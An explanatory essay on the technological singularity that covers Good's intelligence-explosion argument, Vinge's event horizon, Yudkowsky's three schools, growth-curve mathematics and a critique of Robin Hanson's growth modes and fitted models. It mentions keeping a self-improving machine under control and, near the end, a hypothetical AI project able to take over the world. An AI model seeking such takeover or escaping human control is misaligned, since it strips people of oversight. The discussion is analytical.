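# The singularity as a sharp break or a continuous acceleration, and Robin Hanson's list of earlier singularities

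## What "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future period in which technology, especially machine intelligence, advances so fast that human life changes beyond recognition. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity has no finite value, such as x = 0 for 1/x. Its use for human history goes back at least to a 1950s conversation between the mathematicians John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam. Vinge (1993) recounts in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that they discussed how accelerating technological progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race".

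Writers now use "singularity" in three senses, and a person can believe in any one of these singularities while rejecting the other two. Vernor Vinge means a point past which prediction fails. People who build mathematical models of growth mean the date at which a quantity in the model reaches infinity. The economist Robin Hanson means a large and rapid jump in the economy's growth rate, and by that definition humanity has already been through more than one.

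"Intelligence explosion" is a narrower term that means rapid growth in machine intelligence caused by machines designing better machines. It is a possible cause of a singularity and has its own supporting argument.

### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good had the idea by the end of the 1950s. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, predicted an "explosion" as soon as people could set a good enough machine to work on designing an even better one. The version that everyone cites came six years later, when Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put it in a form that breaks into five steps:

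1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
4. Those machines would be better designers too, and could design machines that are better still.
5. Human intelligence would then fall far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make.

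Vinge includes Good's condition on the last step when he quotes the passage, which is that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

The argument depends most on its fourth step, which Good hardly spells out. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the step implicit and writes it as a chain in which one AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. Good comes close to stating it in his abstract, where he forecasts that ultraintelligent machines will design all later ones. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, takes Good's mechanism as the core meaning of "singularity" and adds that the sequence of ever more intelligent machines depends on each machine actually doing what it is capable of. A machine that could design a successor might have no reason to, or its owners might forbid it.

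Even with that premise, the steps establish only that each machine is smarter than the last. They leave out how big each improvement is and how long it takes. Suppose the first machine improves on its designers by 10 points on some scale, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on, halving each time. The total gain never exceeds 20 points. Or suppose that every machine adds a full 10 points but needs five years to do it. Progress is then steady rather than explosive. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong. Chalmers treats pace separately. He calls a runaway increase in how fast machines think a "speed explosion", and holds that an intelligence explosion could happen with or without one.

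Good also thought that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong, but his argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't assume a date, so the failed prediction doesn't weaken it.

The process in step four is now called recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems help make their own more capable successors. Ord applies the term very broadly, including to cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. In his usage, recursive self-improvement may or may not lead to an intelligence explosion.

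### Vinge's wall

Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, adopted Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and drew a conclusion from it about knowledge. He presented it in 1993 at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He thought superhuman intelligence might come from computers that "wake up", from large networks and their users, from close links between people and machines, or from biology. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

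Vinge predicts what follows by analogy. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can run "what if" simulations in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than selection does. Minds that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would differ from humans about as much as humans differ from other animals. At that point, in Vinge's words, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He reports that science-fiction writers ran into this problem early. Their most careful extrapolations had once reached millions of years ahead, but now stopped after a few decades at what he calls an opaque wall.

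The idea of a singularity combines the claim that change will become very fast with the claim that we can't foresee what comes after, and the argument for the first does little to support the second. Vinge separates "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different kind. He suggests that a dog's mind running at high speed might think for a thousand years without arriving at a single human insight. A society of sped-up humans would be exhausting to follow, but its members would still want things we recognise, so the claim that we can't foresee what comes after depends on strong superhumanity.

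Vinge did not treat the future after the singularity as completely unknowable either. The same paper loosely predicts that the change will probably come faster than any earlier technical revolution, that human extinction is possible, and that later minds will copy and merge parts of themselves. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on the idea, and thirteen did. In a message that Hanson passed on to the discussion list, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and progress after it would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Hanson had already said that he found little to object to in that wording, and that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. The exchange left a claim of degree,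 that the future becomes harder to understand, by some amount, for people who have not changed.

Vinge also said what would count as evidence against his view. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of the day might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude (a factor of ten billion). In that case, he expected that computer performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s and no runaway would ever start. People would still have riches and clever gadgets, but Vinge would not call this a singularity because it would lack superhuman intelligence, which he considered essential.

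### Three schools, and where they clash

By the 2000s people were mixing these ideas together. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tried to separate them in a short essay on the institute's blog (MIRI 2007). He sorted views of the singularity into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

The school of accelerating change holds that technological change speeds up because new technology helps produce more technology. On this view, change is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago, so people underestimate future change when they expect about as much as they have already lived through. In its strong form, the school holds that technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive. The inventor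 Ray Kurzweil is its best-known advocate.

The event horizon school is Vinge's. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that a future with better minds in it will be stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do without being at least as smart, so the future after such minds is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrates this with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. To know where it will move, a person has to play at its level. But the example also shows how much the strong claim overreaches, because a club player who can't guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict with great confidence who will win.

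Good and Yudkowsky both belong to the intelligence explosion school. If intelligence is the source of technology, then technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The school's strong claim is that this loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average were 0.9, a single improvement would lead to about ten in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) and the reaction would die out. Above one, the arithmetic sets no limit, and Yudkowsky expects the process to produce minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones before it reaches a physical limit.

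Yudkowsky's main point is that the core claims support each other while the strong claims tend to contradict each other. For example, a forecaster might make a prediction for 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the strong event horizon claim, that nobody can predict anything about 2099. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, because once machines do the research, progress should run at the speed of transistors and outpace Moore's law. Though Yudkowsky does not work through this case, the strong event horizon and intelligence explosion claims also contradict each other, because a rapid ascent to superintelligence is itself a fairly detailed prediction about what happens after the event horizon.

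Yudkowsky treats the event horizon as the original meaning because, he says, Vinge coined the word. But in his own paper, Vinge credits von Neumann with using it earlier, and says von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, which would put him closer to accelerating change.

### Exponential, super-exponential and hyperbolic growth

The schools disagree largely about the shape of the growth curve. Growth is exponential when a quantity grows by a constant percentage each year, so its doubling time stays the same. It is super-exponential when that percentage keeps rising, so the doubling time gets shorter. Hyperbolic growth is super-exponential growth that follows a power law and would reach infinity at a finite date.

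The table starts two quantities at 100. Both double in the first 16 years.

| Year | Every doubling takes 16 years | Each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 141 | 133 |
| 16 | 200 | 200 |
| 24 | 283 | 400 |
| 28 | 336 | 800 |
| 30 | 367 | 1,600 |
| 31 | 383 | 3,200 |
| 32 | 400 | no finite value |

The left column is exponential. The right column is hyperbolic and follows the formula 3,200 / (32 − t), where t is the year. Its doublings take 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, then ever smaller fractions of a year, so any number of them fits within 32 years. After twenty doublings, the quantity has grown about a millionfold, and about sixteen minutes remain before year 32, when the formula divides by zero. The exponential quantity takes 320 years to double twenty times. Early on the two are hard to tell apart, and at year 8 the hyperbolic quantity is smaller.

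Modellers usually write both cases as one equation, which Ord gives as

$$\dot{A} = kA^r$$

Here A is the growing quantity, the dot marks its rate of change, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly that rate depends on the current level of A. Growth is exponential when r is 1 and hyperbolic when r is above 1. The right column of the table uses an r of 2.

Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity, though the equation can suggest otherwise. Suppose the first doubling takes 16 years, the second takes half of that, the third a third, the fourth a quarter, and so on. Growth keeps speeding up, and a millionfold increase takes only about 58 years, but the sum of the doubling times has no limit, so the quantity is finite at every date. Ord reserves the term "singular growth" for curves that do become infinite at a particular date.

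Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes in the infinity itself. A colony of bacteria grows exponentially until it runs short of food, and an exponential still describes its early growth correctly. A hyperbola might likewise fit AI progress over many orders of magnitude and then fail near some ceiling. Physicists often read a singularity in a model as a sign that the model must break down before that point. Ord suggests reading year 32 in the same way, as a date by which something missing from the equation has to take over.

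### Four meanings of "discontinuity"

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) studies the claim that self-improving AI leads to a singularity, a "fundamental discontinuity in human history". This fairly describes what many people believe, but it doesn't specify what is discontinuous, and there are at least four candidates.

The level of something might jump, so that world product (the value of all goods and services produced worldwide in a year) goes from one figure to a far higher one with almost no values in between. The growth rate might jump while the level changes smoothly. Events might depart from the earlier trend, so that a curve fitted to the old data no longer fits the new data. Or people might lose the ability to predict, which is a change in forecasters and might not appear on any graph.

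Suppose an economy has grown by 1% a year for centuries, and then its growth rate rises overnight to 10% and stays there. If output was 100 on the day of the change, it is 110 a year later, where the old rate would have given 101. Output rises continuously throughout, but its growth rate has jumped tenfold, and its doubling time has dropped from about 70 years to just over seven. After thirty years output is around 1,745, against 135 on the old trend. Even so, anyone who learns the new rate can forecast output about as well as before, while someone with only the old records would forecast far too low. An economist could correctly call the change continuous, based on the level of output, or the sharpest break in history, based on the growth rate.

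Departure from trend is the hardest of the four to pin down, because it depends on which trend the observer has in mind. The numbers in the table's right-hand column break away from an exponential fitted to the first 16 years at about year 20, but a single hyperbola fits them from the start until just before year 32. People who call the singularity a sharp break and people who call it a continuous acceleration can agree on every number, and mostly disagree about which curve the numbers were following.

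The writers above also mean different kinds of break. Vinge's claim is mainly about prediction. Yudkowsky's is about the growth rate and the trend, since he expects the timescale of progress to change once machines do the thinking. Kurzweil's school expects huge change but says it will follow the existing trend.

Robin Hanson describes economic history as a sequence of growth modes, long eras in which the economy grows at a roughly constant exponential rate, with short transitions to a much faster rate between them. On this account, the growth rate has jumped several times, but the size of the economy never has. The philosopher Nick Bostrom begins his book *Superintelligence* with the same pattern, though he adds that he does not place much weight on it. A rival account treats the same past as a single curve that has been steepening for millennia, with no jump in either the size of the economy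 or its growth rate, so even a very fast future would continue the same pattern.

In the remaining account, which derives from Good, the cause is a new feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Economic history can, at least in principle, test growth modes against the single curve, because both are claims about the past. It offers much less evidence about a loop that was not running for most of that history. Evidence about the loop has to come from AI research itself, specifically from how much each system improves on the last and how long each round takes.

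## Robin Hanson's list of earlier singularities

In *Economics of the Singularity*, published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in June 2008, the economist Robin Hanson defines singularities as jumps in the economy's growth rate. He counts farming and industry as earlier singularities and says a third may lie ahead. At each earlier one, growth became between 60 and 250 times as fast, and the change took much less time than the old economy had needed to double.

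### The five eras

Hanson counts "perhaps five eras", starting with the universe. Most of the table's figures for the universe and for brains come from *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, an earlier Hanson essay that Hal Finney (2004) forwarded to a mailing list.

| Era | What doubles | Doubling time | Doublings so far | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Universe | Distance between galaxies | 10 billion years | about 1 | – |
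| Brains | Mass of the largest animal brain | 33 million years | 16 | 300 times |
| Hunting | Number of humans | 225,000 to 250,000 years | 9 | 150 times |
| Farming | Number of humans | 900 years | 7 | 250 times |
| Industry | World product | 15 years | 10 | 60 times |

Hanson's figures for the human eras are mostly consistent. He estimates that about 10,000 proto-humans two million years ago grew to about 4 million modern humans by the start of farming. That is 8.6 doublings, a 400-fold increase, so each doubling took about 230,000 years. In 2008 he rounds this to 250,000 years, which is 278 times farming's doubling time of 900 years. His figure of 250 fits the 225,000 years he gave in 2004. For industry, 900 years divided by 15 is exactly 60. The three doubling times correspond to annual growth rates of roughly 0.0003%, 0.08% and 5%. In the 900 years a farming economy took to double, a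 hunting economy would have grown by about a quarter of one percent.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the technical paper behind the list, starts counting farming's seven doublings around 4800 BC, when farming became the larger part of the world economy. People began to farm about 10,000 years ago, and counting from then would give nearly eleven doublings before industry. Farmers were already multiplying at the new rate before 4800 BC, but there were too few of them to affect the total much.

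Hanson also requires the switch to be quick compared with the old doubling time, and some transitions meet this condition better than others. He says the agricultural revolution took a few millennia, which is one or two percent of a hunting-era doubling, so it easily meets the condition. The industrial revolution took a few centuries, perhaps a third of a farming-era doubling, which is less time but hardly "much less". For the switch from the universe to brains, the condition rules out almost nothing, because the old doubling time is ten billion years.

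The speed-ups are also less alike than Hanson once claimed. In 2004 he called them "remarkably consistent", ranging from 150 to 300. Industry falls inside that range only with a doubling time of about six years, which the world economy is still approaching in his fitted model. With the observed doubling time of 15 years, the range is 60 to 300, so the largest speed-up is five times the smallest instead of twice. The 2008 range of 60 to 250 uses the observed figure for industry but leaves out the 300-fold speed-up from the universe to brains.

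Hanson doubts whether the universe and brain eras belong on the list. In 2008 he called our ability to identify singularities that early, and to judge their relevance, "very speculative", and said that the next singularity would be at least the third and perhaps the fifth. The case for including the universe is the weaker of the two. Hanson wrote in 2004 that its expansion was becoming exponential because of dark energy, so it has not doubled at fixed intervals for most of its history. The list also omits life before animals, which takes up most of the history of life, because Hanson says we know too little about it to work out a growth rate.

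### Why fire, writing and computers are not on it

The 2004 essay leaves out language, fire, writing, cities, printing presses, steam engines, electricity, radio and hundreds of other inventions. Hanson omits them because he thinks each was part of the growth of its era, which continued at about the same rate afterwards, not because he thinks they were unimportant. In the 1998 paper, he says that a change outside the handful of fundamental ones was either mostly irrelevant or bound to happen in some similar form at about the same time. On this view, if one people had not invented writing, the forces already driving the farming economy would have produced something comparable.

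Hanson's explanation starts with diminishing returns. A tractor has thousands of parts, and a huge improvement to one of them usually improves the tractor only a little. The computing power that a given sum buys has doubled every couple of years, but someone who uses a computer for word processing barely notices an upgrade. He adds that most improvements are small and come from the people who build and use things. A system with many parts therefore improves in many small steps, and a system made of such systems improves even more smoothly. The world economy is the largest of these, so its growth should be the smoothest.

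The argument explains why one invention rarely has a visible effect on world product, but not why the growth rate should stay constant for a whole era. Hanson names two forces that act on the rate. Innovators use up the easy ideas, which slows growth, and a bigger economy can explore more ideas, which speeds it up. For growth to be exponential, the two have to cancel almost exactly, and he gives no reason why they should. If the second were slightly stronger, the economy would accelerate just as smoothly, as in the rival account of a single steepening curve.

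The case for steady eras has to rest on data, and the best data cover the decades when computers spread through the economy. The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates show world product growing at a fairly even pace from 1950 to 2003. Hanson finds no short-term acceleration in them that he could credit to a particular technology, and little support for the idea that growth had been speeding up recently. By his test, then, computers don't count as a singularity, at least up to 2003.

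Hanson's list leaves out fire because nobody can show that it changed the growth rate, though it may have. His data series for the two million years before farming contains only two population estimates, about 10,000 people at the start and about half a million around 750,000 BC. The population doubled about every 220,000 years between those dates, and about every 250,000 years from then until farming. These rates agree well with steady growth, but two estimates more than a million years apart could not reveal whether fire had doubled the growth rate for 50,000 years.

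A commenter on Hanson's blog suggested in 2008 that writing fits the timing of the speed-up better than farming does, since people were farming thousands of years before 5000 BC. Hanson had already answered this objection in his 1998 paper, where he argued that a new way of life can grow quickly for millennia while it is still a small part of the economy, so growth in total output should speed up long after the first farmers. This is a reasonable reply, but if a speed-up can come several thousand years after its cause, its date leaves many possible causes open.

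Hanson says we do not know precisely how or why the Industrial Revolution arose. In the 1998 paper he suggests, "though only weakly", that the key was a new way of spreading knowledge, through networks of specialists who wrote to each other. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double. A small sector was thus already growing at the pace the whole economy later reached.

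### From one future singularity to several past ones

The list took ten years to reach its 2008 form. It began with *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), which treated the singularity as a single future event. Hanson used the word for "a period of extremely rapid growth" and asked what would have to happen in the market for investment to cause it.

The two growth modes in that paper are different from the eras on the later list. In the slow mode, people's impatience holds down the rate of return, so better technology mainly leads them to save more. In the fast mode, they already save about as much as they can, and better technology can directly speed up growth. Hanson estimated a savings measure at 13% in 1750, 34% in 1825, 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. Extending that trend to nearly 100%, he estimated that the mode would change in about 2150.

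He thought any single technology was unlikely to bring the date forward. To do so, it would have to raise the return on the worst investment anyone bothers to make, which means improving almost everything at once. Otherwise bottlenecks limit the gain. For example, even if electricity cost nothing to generate, consumers would still pay for moving it, which he says is most of the price.

Bostrom commented in July 1998 that the 2150 date rested on only three data points, not counting a very crude one for 1750. Hanson did not dispute this, and replied that he had recently been working on a different model, a sum of several exponentials fitted to the economist Brad DeLong's estimates of world product since one million BC. That work became the growth-modes paper, whose first version dates from September 1998. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, credits Hanson as the first to study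 economic output over such a long span, where others had used population.

Hanson's use of the word "singularity" changed over time. In an e-mail of April 2000, Hanson (2000) described the growth-modes paper as "predicting an economic 'singularity'", with the word in quotation marks. His 2004 essay adds the universe to the list but never uses the word. By 2008 he was applying it to farming and industry as well as to the future.

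His confidence varied too. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" another mode within a century. In 2004 he said that it allowed "a remarkably precise prediction". The printed 2008 article opens with a statement that he expects a discontinuity "more dramatic" than farming or industry, which he complained on his blog was a bit too bold. In his last draft, he had written that the future economy "may" follow a discontinuity "just as dramatic" as the earlier two. The draft is the better statement of his argument, because a pattern of similar jumps gives no reason to expect a bigger one.

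When Finney forwarded Hanson's 2004 essay, he asked how it fitted with Hanson's 1998 claim that no single technology was likely to start very fast growth. The essay partly answers this. Hanson says that about 70% of world income pays for human labour, so machines that could do almost all human work would affect nearly every product. They would be as widely useful as his 1998 argument required. But he had also argued that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a very widely useful technology, and the essay doesn't explain why these machines would be an exception.

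### Whether "singularity" is the right word

A sceptic can object that the list compares things with no common unit, so the speed-ups at the top of the table depend on what is measured. The distance between galaxies doubles every ten billion years, but the volume of space between them doubles three times as fast, and using volume would cut the jump to brains from 300 times to 100. According to Hanson, the largest animal's body mass doubled every 70 million years, so using body mass instead of brain mass would raise the jump to hunting from 150 times to about 310. In his 1998 paper he concedes that brain size "isn't directly comparable" with world product. He includes it for reference, because an economy of human-like creatures had to wait for a land animal with hands and a large enough brain. That is a good reason to think brains mattered, but it doesn't make the ratio of the two growth rates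 meaningful.

The change of unit between farming and industry is easier to defend. Hanson estimates that population has doubled about every 70 years over the last few centuries, only 13 times as fast as under farming. He gets 60 by switching to world product, and he has a good reason to switch. Before industry, he argues, population soon caught up with any increase in wealth and kept most people near subsistence, so population and output grew at about the same rate. World product would therefore also have doubled about every 900 years under farming, so the 60-fold jump isn't an artifact of the change of unit. This assumes that income per person stayed roughly flat, as DeLong also assumed when he turned old population figures into estimates of output.

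The sceptic might also say that Hanson chose the eras in hindsight, from a history already commonly divided into hunting, farming and industry. Hanson raises this worry himself in 2004, asking whether the events on his list are "just arbitrary markers" in a long history of fairly continuous change. He answers that they separate distinct periods of exponential growth, so they are identified by growth rates rather than by our interest in ourselves. That answer can be tested for the three human eras, because one data series covers them all. No single series covers galaxies, brains and people, so Hanson chose the entries at the top of the list by his own judgement.

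Even the human part of the list is less settled than the table suggests. In *Growth Mode Jump Example*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson discusses a model in which people could begin to build up complex skills, such as art and toolmaking, only once groups lived close enough together to copy each other's improvements. He calls this the start of a new growth mode. The model is meant to explain how modern human behaviour began, and archaeologists think that behaviour has existed for only a small fraction of the two million years listed for hunting. If this was a new growth mode, the table should list it separately from hunting.

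Another reader of the blog was puzzled that the flattest stretch of DeLong's growth chart ran from the golden age of Greece to the end of the Roman Empire, since most people think of Greece as a high point of civilisation. Hanson replied that historians disagree about population in that period, though he could also have said that his test measures growth rather than cultural achievement. If the population estimates are too uncertain for a thousand years of little growth to count against him, they are also weak evidence that the farming economy grew at a steady rate.

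The most basic objection is that Hanson's singularities differ from what Good and Vinge described. Good wrote about machines that design better machines, and neither farming nor industry involved any. At the start of his 1993 paper, Vinge compares the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. By that comparison, the closest earlier event is the appearance of humans, and everything from the first farm to the first computer happened within one era. A reader made a similar argument to Hanson in 2008, suggesting that human evolution was the only real singularity on his list because afterwards people could pass on ideas in words as well as genes.

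The magazine's own contributors disagreed about whether a singularity requires greater-than-human intelligence. In the issue's introduction, quoted in Thinking as Hobby's blog post *IEEE on The Singularity* (2008), Glenn Zorpette says the singularity will begin shortly after engineers build the first computer with such intelligence. Hanson says in his article for the same issue that machines able to do most mental work *as well as* people would be enough for very rapid growth, however slowly they improved after that. He finds a runaway series of ever smarter machines interesting, but unlikely any time soon. Vinge reserves the word "singularity" for changes that involve superhuman intelligence, but he praised Hanson's article for its "spectacular insights". Hanson wrote that reading the whole issue saddened him, because opponents rarely engaged with each other's arguments.

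The past switches would also have felt different from the imagined one. During a 60-year life in the farming era, the world economy grew by about 5%, less than it now grows in two years at Hanson's industrial rate, and nobody would have noticed a singularity. Hanson measures how sudden a switch was against the doubling time of the old economy, so a change spread over a hundred generations can count as abrupt. The next switch would be measured against a doubling time of 15 years, and people would live through all of it. Vinge's loss of foresight is a problem for people making plans, and the agricultural revolution was far too slow to surprise any of them.

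Hanson defines "singularity", so his use of the word isn't a mistake. If his figures hold, the growth rate has twice risen at least sixtyfold and then levelled off, so no one can dismiss a third jump by saying that economies never behave that way. But calling all three events singularities doesn't show that they have the same cause. Yudkowsky later borrowed the list in his debate with Hanson, which was collected as a book. He said that a project with a real chance of taking over the world would need an invention on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry. He was ranking inventions by importance, while Hanson had ranked eras by growth rate. An AI system could therefore meet Yudkowsky's standard on the day someone switched it on, but it would not meet Hanson's until the world economy had begun to double in weeks or months.

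## How the growth-mode model is fitted and what a transition is in it

The doubling times for hunting, farming and industry on Hanson's list come from curves that he fitted to two million years of world product. The May 2000 version of his growth-modes paper presents two models. They give nearly the same results for the past but predict different growth rates for the economy now.

### Two million years in 54 numbers

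Hanson uses 54 estimates of world product, from two million BC to AD 2000. Most come from DeLong, who combined modern output statistics with population estimates for much earlier periods. DeLong converted population into output using a simple rule that links income per person to population growth. Hanson measures world product in people living at subsistence, so if four million people have just enough to live on, world product is four million.

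DeLong had used three population figures, published in 1960, for dates before 10,000 BC. Hanson, who calls these figures forty-year-old speculations, replaced them with two newer estimates, for two million years ago and 750,000 BC.

All of Hanson's claims about industry are affected by an adjustment to the modern end of the series. To allow for new kinds of goods, DeLong (1998) multiplied the growth in output per person since 1800 by an extra factor of four, which he chose "somewhat arbitrarily". He also published a series without the adjustment, for readers who disliked so large a correction, but he preferred the adjusted series, and Hanson uses that one. Over two centuries, a factor of four adds about 0.7% a year to growth. Without it, an economy that doubles every 15 years would take nearly 18. The adjustment alarmed Hal Finney when he read the draft that Hanson circulated in March 2000,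 and he wondered how meaningful it was to estimate world product over millennia.

### A sum of exponentials

Hanson fits his curves to the logarithm of world product, choosing the parameters that minimize the sum of squared errors. Using logarithms means that an error of a factor of two counts the same in 5000 BC as in 1990. If he had fitted output itself, errors in the last few decades would have far outweighed all earlier ones.

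Hanson's first model is a sum of several exponentials. Each part of the economy grows at its own constant rate, and the slow parts start out much larger. Suppose an old economy of 99 units grows at 0.1% a year, and a new one of 1 unit grows at 5%. The total grows at about 0.15%, and someone who saw only the total would hardly notice the new part. A century later, with both rates unchanged, the new part is larger than the old and the total is growing at 2.8%.

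A sum of four exponentials fits the data well, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The 860-year term becomes the largest in 4700 BC, the 58-year term in 1730 and the 15-year term in 1903. Three of the modes are easy to recognise as hunting, farming and industry, but Hanson labels the 58-year mode with two question marks instead of a name. It seems to be there only because the world moved from farming to industry more slowly than a plain sum of those two terms allows. A sum of three exponentials fits visibly much worse.

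Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for the sum of four exponentials and 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. He doesn't say what these are percentages of, but they are probably percentages of the logarithm of world product. They can hardly be percentages of world product itself. A curve that doubles every 860 years more than doubles over the thousand years of Greece and Rome, when DeLong's series barely grows. If the series were completely flat, the curve would have to be off by about 50% at some point. If the errors are in the logarithm, then for an economy of 200 million people at subsistence, the sum of exponentials is typically off by a factor of 1.4 and the hyperbola by a factor of nearly seven.

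The gap between the two is still large, but some of it arises because four exponentials are more flexible, with eight adjustable numbers (a size and a growth rate for each) compared with at most three for a hyperbola. Hanson notes that the largest remaining errors look like fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years, which neither of his models is meant to describe.

### Letting a transition be slow

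To get rid of the unexplained 58-year mode, Hanson changes how the parts combine. Instead of adding an old part x to a new part y, he uses a formula that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form:

$$C = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

The power a sets how the two parts interact. When a is 1, the formula adds the two parts. When a is very large, C is close to whichever part is larger, so the economy switches abruptly from one growth rate to the other. When a is small and positive, each part greatly raises the value of the other, and the switch is slow. Hanson gets three modes by combining hunting with farming, then combining the result with industry, using a separate power each time.

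| Mode | Doubling time | Overtakes the older part | Raised world product | Power a |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – | about 480 times | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 190 times | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | at least 590 times | 0.094 |

The fourth column compares world product at the end of each mode with what the earlier modes alone would have produced by then. Hanson counts industry only up to 2000. In the abstract of his December 2000 version, he keeps the same three modes and says that each raised world product by a factor of a few hundred.

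The main advantage of the CES model is that every mode now has a name. It lowers the average error only slightly, from 1.8% to 1.7%, and the total squared error by 8.5%. Both models have eight adjustable parameters, so the better fit doesn't come from extra flexibility.

The number of modes still depends on the data. In the March 2000 draft, which used the old population figures, Hanson's CES model had two modes before farming, with doubling times of about 1.4 million and 130,000 years. After he replaced three prehistoric data points with two others, one of those modes disappeared. The fit for later periods barely changed, with farming's doubling time going from 908 to 909 years and industry's staying at 6.3 years.

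### The growth rate climbs along an S-curve

The formula also determines how a transition unfolds. Let x grow at a constant rate g, and y at a faster constant rate h. Taking the logarithm of C and differentiating it gives the growth rate of the whole economy:

$$\frac{\dot{C}}{C} = \frac{g\,x^a + h\,y^a}{x^a + y^a} = g + (h-g)\,s$$

Here s is the weight on the new part, y^a / (x^a + y^a). Because x and y are both exponentials, their ratio is one too, and s can be written as

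$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(h-g)(t-T)}}$$

where T is the date at which the two parts are equal. This is the logistic curve, the S-shape that also describes a rumour spreading through a town. It starts near 0, passes one half at T and levels off near 1. The economy's growth rate therefore rises smoothly from g to h, at a speed of a times the gap between them.

(Hanson says that when a is 0 the two growth rates simply add, which isn't quite right. As a approaches 0, s stays at one half, so the economy grows at the average of the two rates. The slip doesn't affect his fits.)

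The weight s is 10% when y^a is a ninth of x^a and 90% when y^a is nine times x^a, so the ratio of y^a to x^a rises 81-fold between those points. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so the climb from 10% to 90% takes 4.39 / (a(h − g)) years.

For farming, the gap between the two rates is about 0.076% a year and *a* is 2.4, so the climb takes about 2,400 years, from roughly 6060 BC to 3650 BC. For industry, the gap is 10.9% a year and *a* is 0.094, so the climb takes about 430 years, from 1806 to 2234, and on this fit the Industrial Revolution is about half finished.

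The transition to farming lasts 2,400 years, about 1% of the hunting economy's doubling time, while the transition to industry lasts 430 years, about 47% of the farming economy's doubling time. The transition to farming is therefore much sharper relative to the old economy's doubling time, as Hanson's rougher dates also suggested. It is also sharper relative to the new economy's doubling time, since a farming economy doubles fewer than three times in 2,400 years, but an economy with a doubling time of 6.3 years would double 68 times in 430 years.

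The same calculation explains why the plain sum needed the extra 58-year mode. With a equal to 1, the climb from farming's growth rate to a 15-year doubling time would take only about 97 years, but the real change took longer.

In both models, world product, its growth rate and the rate at which growth speeds up all change smoothly, and a true break would require an infinite value of a. In Hanson's account, the growth rate rises along an S-curve during each transition and then stays nearly constant until the next, whereas on a single accelerating curve it keeps rising.

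Hanson's main graph makes the steps look more dramatic than they are. It plots world product against the logarithm of the number of years before 2050, and on that scale each exponential looks like a rise followed by a plateau. When Finney asked why the next transition didn't level off as the earlier ones did, Hanson replied that this depended on the reference date. He also plots growth rates against world product, which needs no reference date, but that graph looks noisier.

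The two models give these growth rates, in percent a year:

| Year | Sum of four exponentials | CES with three modes |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1500 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1700 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1800 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 1900 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 1950 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| 2000 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| 2020 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| 2100 | 4.7 | 8.0 |
| Eventually | 4.7 | 11.6 |

Up to 1950, the growth rates of the sum and the CES model differ by less than half a percentage point. After that, the sum has almost reached its final growth rate, while the CES model is still rising towards a rate more than twice as high. Finney doubted that industry could keep doubling every 6.3 years and thought 15 or 58 years more reasonable. Hanson answered that growth halfway through a transition is half its final rate, so a doubling time of 15 years over the previous half century was consistent with the model.

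### Whether a small fast sector takes over

In Hanson's economic interpretation of the equations, many activities grow much faster than the economy around them, but nearly all slow down once the size of that economy limits them. Very rarely, a fast-growing activity changes the economy so much that everything else speeds up to match. A transition is then the period in which a new sector, growing at its own steady rate, becomes large enough to determine the growth rate of the whole economy.

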